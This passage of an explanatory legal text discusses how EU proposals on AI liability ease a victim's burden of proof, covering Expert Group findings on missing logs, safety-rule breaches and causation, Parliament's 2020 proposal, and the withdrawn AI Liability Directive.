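Bertolini and Episcopo doubt that finding 27 is clear enough to achieve this. They expect courts to apply the test of disproportionate difficulty inconsistently, and they note that the experts never settled whether the EU or each country should enact the changes. The criticism is fair, since the wording doesn't specify what the cost must be disproportionate to. Almost any expert opinion costs too much for a claim over a scratched car, but a €30,000 opinion might be modest relative to the claim of a permanently disabled pedestrian and still be more than she can pay. She would also have to sue before knowing who bears the burden of proof.

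### Missing or withheld logs

The experts wanted producers to build in logging where it is proportionate and the recorded information is typically essential for reconstructing an accident. They would require logs in self-driving cars, because accidents are frequent and the extra cost is small, but not in an AI-equipped doll, because it would have to record children's conversations.

Under Finding 22, if logs are absent or the defendant will not share them, the court should presume that the missing information would have proven the victim's point, unless the defendant proves otherwise. In Illustration 16, two self-driving cars collide and B is injured. Such cars would normally exchange signals to settle which one enters the lane first. B sues A, the owner of the other car, and A refuses to disclose the car's logs. The court therefore presumes that A's car signalled B's car to go first but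 then went first.

In Illustration 17, A cannot produce the data because her car never recorded it, and she may have to compensate B for that reason alone. Finding 23 would then let her recover the money from the producer that failed to equip the car with logging. This is fair to A, who could hardly have added logging herself, although she has to bring a second claim and bears the risk that the producer is insolvent.

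The presumption covers only what the missing information would have shown. If a hospital withholds its surgical robot's record of alerts, a court could presume that the staff ignored a warning. The record would probably not show whether the hospital had trained the staff, so the patient would need other evidence that it had not.

Bertolini and Episcopo point out that a defendant can easily avoid the presumption by handing over the data. The victim then has to pay an engineer to find and interpret the relevant part, and people with small claims will often give up. The Expert Group wanted victims to receive the data in a readable format. A victim who still could not afford the analysis might invoke finding 27, but would then have to argue about what counts as disproportionate.

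### What a victim's expert would have to show

Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, worked through three invented accidents to see how much an expert could establish with full access to documents and logs. Most of these researchers worked at the European Commission's research centre.

In one of the cases, a street-cleaning robot hits a baby stroller parked in front of an advertising banner with similar colours, and the baby is slightly injured. The robot's vision software may have mistaken the stroller for part of the banner. Vandals may have put stickers on the banner to confuse the software, or a hacker may have taken control of the robot. The operator may have failed to install an update, or the employee watching the fleet from a control room may have been inattentive.

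The expert would need the technical documentation and the recordings from the minutes around the collision. If the robot keeps a list of the objects it detects and the stroller is missing from it, she can show that the robot failed to recognise the stroller. She may also rule out interference with the sensors if the raw data look normal. But she cannot easily rule out that the stroller, left without its brake on, rolled into the robot. The defendant might also show that the same robot stops correctly in slightly different light.

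In another case, a delivery drone hits a child who runs towards it as it lands. If the drone detected the child, the expert has to find out why it did not abort the landing, which requires data on the wind, the planned route and the speed of each rotor. Some drones might use a single model that turns sensor readings directly into rotor commands, so there may be no intermediate step that a person could interpret.

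Fernández Llorca and colleagues conclude that the law should ease the victim's burden. They deliberately assumed the worst case, in which the victim sues the makers of the AI components and has to explain how the software works. A claim that an operator breached finding 16 may be easier to prove in one respect, because an installation record should show a missed update without any analysis of the model. The victim would find it harder to show that the updated software would have recognised the stroller.

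### Breach of a safety rule

Under finding 24, breaking a safety rule can shift the burden of proving fault, causation or the existence of a defect, if the rule was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. In Illustration 18, someone hacks a victim's home Wi-Fi in a way typical of security gaps in connected household devices. The victim shows that her connected kettle did not meet a legally binding cybersecurity standard. The kettle's producer then has to prove that the hacker got in through a different device. If the kettle's handle had snapped and she had scalded herself, the breach of the cybersecurity rule would not have shifted the burden of proof.

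Only rules adopted by lawmakers count, not technical standards that develop in practice. A deployer's duty under the AI Act to monitor a high-risk system might now count, at least where monitoring should have prevented the injury.

Bertolini and Episcopo reply that proving the breach can itself require complex technical tests. Small manufacturers often find certification too expensive, so a private person can hardly be expected to pay for similar tests. This difficulty is serious for the owner of the kettle. It matters less if a regulator has already found the breach, or if the rule is as simple as a deadline for installing updates.

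They would also hold a company liable without further enquiry if it broke a safety rule. Taken literally, that goes too far, because a retailer that missed a compulsory update would have to pay even if it could prove that a falling roof tile had knocked the robot into the pedestrian.

The experts also considered the converse rule, under which a company that complied with the safety rules would be presumed not to be at fault or not to have caused the harm. They rejected it because it would not help victims who struggle to prove their case, and because digital threats change so quickly that providers should have to watch the market and react to new dangers faster than any rulemaker could. Under the converse rule, the maker of the heating controller could rely on its certificate even if it had ignored a month of complaints. The rule would therefore weaken the duty in finding 17 to monitor products.

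### Did the breach cause the harm?

A victim may be able to prove that a machine injured her but not that anyone's carelessness caused the injury. The pedestrian knows that the robot hit her, which satisfies the condition in finding 27. If the retailer then fails to prove that it took proper care, the missing update may still have had nothing to do with the accident.

Under finding 25, the victim generally has to prove causation. If the retailer broke a safety rule by neglecting the update, finding 24 can shift this burden too. Otherwise, under finding 26, a court may make causation easier to prove after weighing several factors. These include how likely it is that the technology contributed to the harm, whether it had a known defect, and how serious the harm is. The court should also consider whether anyone can trace what happened inside the system and whether the victim can obtain and understand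 the data.

The Expert Group offered these factors as guidance because it feared that a specific measure would interfere with national rules of procedure. It was bolder about fault than about causation. Some countries already go further on causation in particular fields. In Germany, for example, courts presume that a doctor's grave error caused the patient's harm if the error was capable of causing it.

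One factor in finding 26 is the combined likelihood of all the causes within one party's sphere. Illustration 19 applies this factor to a small delivery robot that injures a pedestrian for reasons nobody can establish. The robot may have been defective from the start, the retailer may have missed a necessary update, or an employee may have overloaded it. A hacker may have manipulated it, teenagers may have jumped on it, or a roof tile may have hit it.

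The experts gave no probabilities for these causes, so the following figures are invented. If the missed update has a probability of 30%, and overloading and an original defect have 15% each, the causes in the retailer's sphere total 60%. The hacker, the teenagers and the roof tile account for the remaining 40%. No single cause is more likely than not, so the pedestrian could not prove that the missed update was to blame. But 60% is above the 50% threshold that the experts suggested as an example, so the retailer might have to prove that none of the causes in its sphere triggered the accident. This is not certain, because the experts' illustration requires the retailer's share to "significantly" exceed the rest.

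The result also depends on whether the original defect counts against the retailer. It should if the retailer is strictly liable for the robot. If the claim is based on fault, a hidden flaw that a careful buyer could not have discovered arguably does not count against the retailer. The retailer's share then falls to 45%, and this factor no longer helps the pedestrian. She might still succeed on other grounds, for example if the robot's logs are missing or a safety rule required the update. In a real case, the percentages would be rough estimates, and the parties' experts would probably disagree about them.

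### Parliament's proposal of 2020

The European Parliament adopted its proposal for a regulation on AI liability in October 2020. For systems outside the high-risk list, Article 8 would have presumed that the operator was at fault. Unlike finding 27, it would not have required the victim to show that proof was disproportionately difficult.

Parliament turned the duties in finding 16 into a defence. An operator could avoid liability by proving that it had selected a suitable system "for the right task and skills", put it into operation properly, monitored it and regularly installed all available updates. It could also avoid liability by proving that someone had activated the system without its knowledge, even though it had taken all reasonable precautions. Producers would have had to give information to both the operator and the victim.

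Wendehorst thought this defence might be too strict, because an operator seemed to have to prove that it had fulfilled every duty, including those that could not have affected the outcome. Suppose a shop's cleaning robot injures a customer because an employee sent it into a crowded aisle. A missing update could defeat the shop's defence even though it had nothing to do with the accident. The shop may deserve to pay anyway because of the employee's mistake, but the rule would be harsher if the employee had done nothing wrong and the update only changed the robot's display language.

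She also objected that Article 8 applied to consumers. The owner of a smart lawnmower or kitchen stove would have had to keep it updated regardless of his digital skills, and could have faced liability that national law would almost never have imposed.

The recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) soften both points, though Wendehorst considered the drafting unclear. Under Recital 18, courts should expect less of consumers than of professionals. The recital also contains presumptions in the operator's favour. For example, an operator that chose a system certified under a voluntary scheme would be presumed to have chosen carefully.

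That comes close to the converse rule that the Expert Group rejected, but the experts worried mainly about providers that need to react to new threats. A small clinic choosing a diagnostic program has more reason to rely on a certificate than the company that wrote the program does. But a certificate should not protect a clinic that already knows the program performs badly on its patients.

### The AI Liability Directive

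The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive*, proposed in September 2022, was more cautious. The Commission declined to reverse the burden of proof because it feared exposing providers, operators and users to greater liability and slowing the adoption of AI. During its consultation, businesses had also warned against a complete reversal. The victim would still have had to prove fault, but a court could then have presumed that the fault led to the AI system's harmful output.

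Under Article 4, this presumption had three conditions. The victim had to show that the defendant breached a duty of care directly intended to prevent the damage that occurred. The breach had to be reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output or its failure to produce one. And the victim had to prove that this output or failure gave rise to the damage. The second condition would have been met if an operator let a robot leave the area to which a safety rule confined it and the robot then hit someone outside that area, but not if the operator had only failed to file a document with an authority.

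This is almost the reverse of finding 27, under which the victim must prove that the technology caused the harm and the defendant must disprove fault. The Commission's version would have helped the pedestrian who could prove that the retailer missed an update but not that the update would have prevented the accident. It would have done less for someone who did not know what the retailer had done wrong.

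Article 3 addressed that problem by allowing a court to order the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose relevant evidence if the victim presented enough facts to make her claim plausible. If the defendant disobeyed, the court would presume the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove. This resembles finding 22, but Article 3 covered only evidence that the defendant had at its disposal, so it would not have helped a victim if the system had never recorded the data.

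The proposal did not create new duties for users, the European Commission's term at the time for people and organisations that use AI systems. A user could be at fault for breaching certain requirements of the AI Act or other duties under EU or national law. The Commission mentioned that national law might require a user to choose a system with particular characteristics for a given task, which is close to the duty of choice in finding 16.

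It also avoided the two problems that Wendehorst had identified in Parliament's text. A defendant could rebut the presumption by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage, so an irrelevant update would not have mattered. The presumption would not have applied to a private person who simply switched on a device for its intended purpose. It could have applied if he materially interfered with how the device operated or ignored the instructions when choosing where to use it.

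For systems that were not high-risk, courts would have applied the presumption only if the victim would otherwise find it excessively difficult to prove causation. For high-risk systems, they would not have applied it if the victim could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise. Including expertise partly addresses Bertolini and Episcopo's objection about logs, since a victim who had the data but could find no one to interpret it would still have had the presumption.

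### The withdrawal

The directive never became law. The Commission announced in its work programme of 11 February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement followed a Paris summit at which US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation of AI, but adds that the proposal's prospects were already poor. According to the European Parliament's tracking page, *AI liability directive*, Poland was interested in continuing work on the proposal while it chaired the Council of the EU in the first half of 2025.

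The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025 and published it in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October, as the Council of the European Union's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) records.

The withdrawal left the rules on proving an operator's fault to national law. The new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to prove a defect in a claim against a manufacturer, but it does not help a pedestrian who sues a retailer for neglecting an update. By default, the law of the country where the damage occurs governs her claim. If the same model of robot injures one person in Vienna and another in Lyon, the two victims may have to prove different things.
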